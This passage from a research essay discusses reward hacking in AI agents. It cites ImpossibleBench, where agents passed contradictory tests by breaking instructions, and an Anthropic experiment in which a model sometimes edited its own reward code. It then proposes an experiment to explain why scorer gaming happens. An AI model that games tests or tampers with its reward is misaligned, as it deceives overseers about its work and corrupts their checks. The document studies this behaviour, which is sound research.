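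*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version. Passing these tests is a clear sign of gaming, but the rate of gaming may be much lower on ordinary tasks, which agents can pass honestly.

Direct changes to a reward function were much rarer in an earlier experiment by Anthropic. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, then gave it access to its own reward code. The model edited the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's claim that reward training rarely produces agents that seek the reward signal itself, although a model could seek reward and still not find this way of getting it, or not risk using it.

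These rates describe models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The measurements don't show what the agents represented as under their control, and there seems to be no published study linking scorer gaming to a learned boundary between what an agent controls and the rest of its environment. An agent could edit a test because it has learned that its edits change its score, or because training strengthened a habit of editing tests. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by training two copies of a model, letting one copy's edits to the scorer take effect and silently reversing the other's. They could then check whether only the first copy represents its score as something its edits can change, and whether removing that representation stops the gaming.
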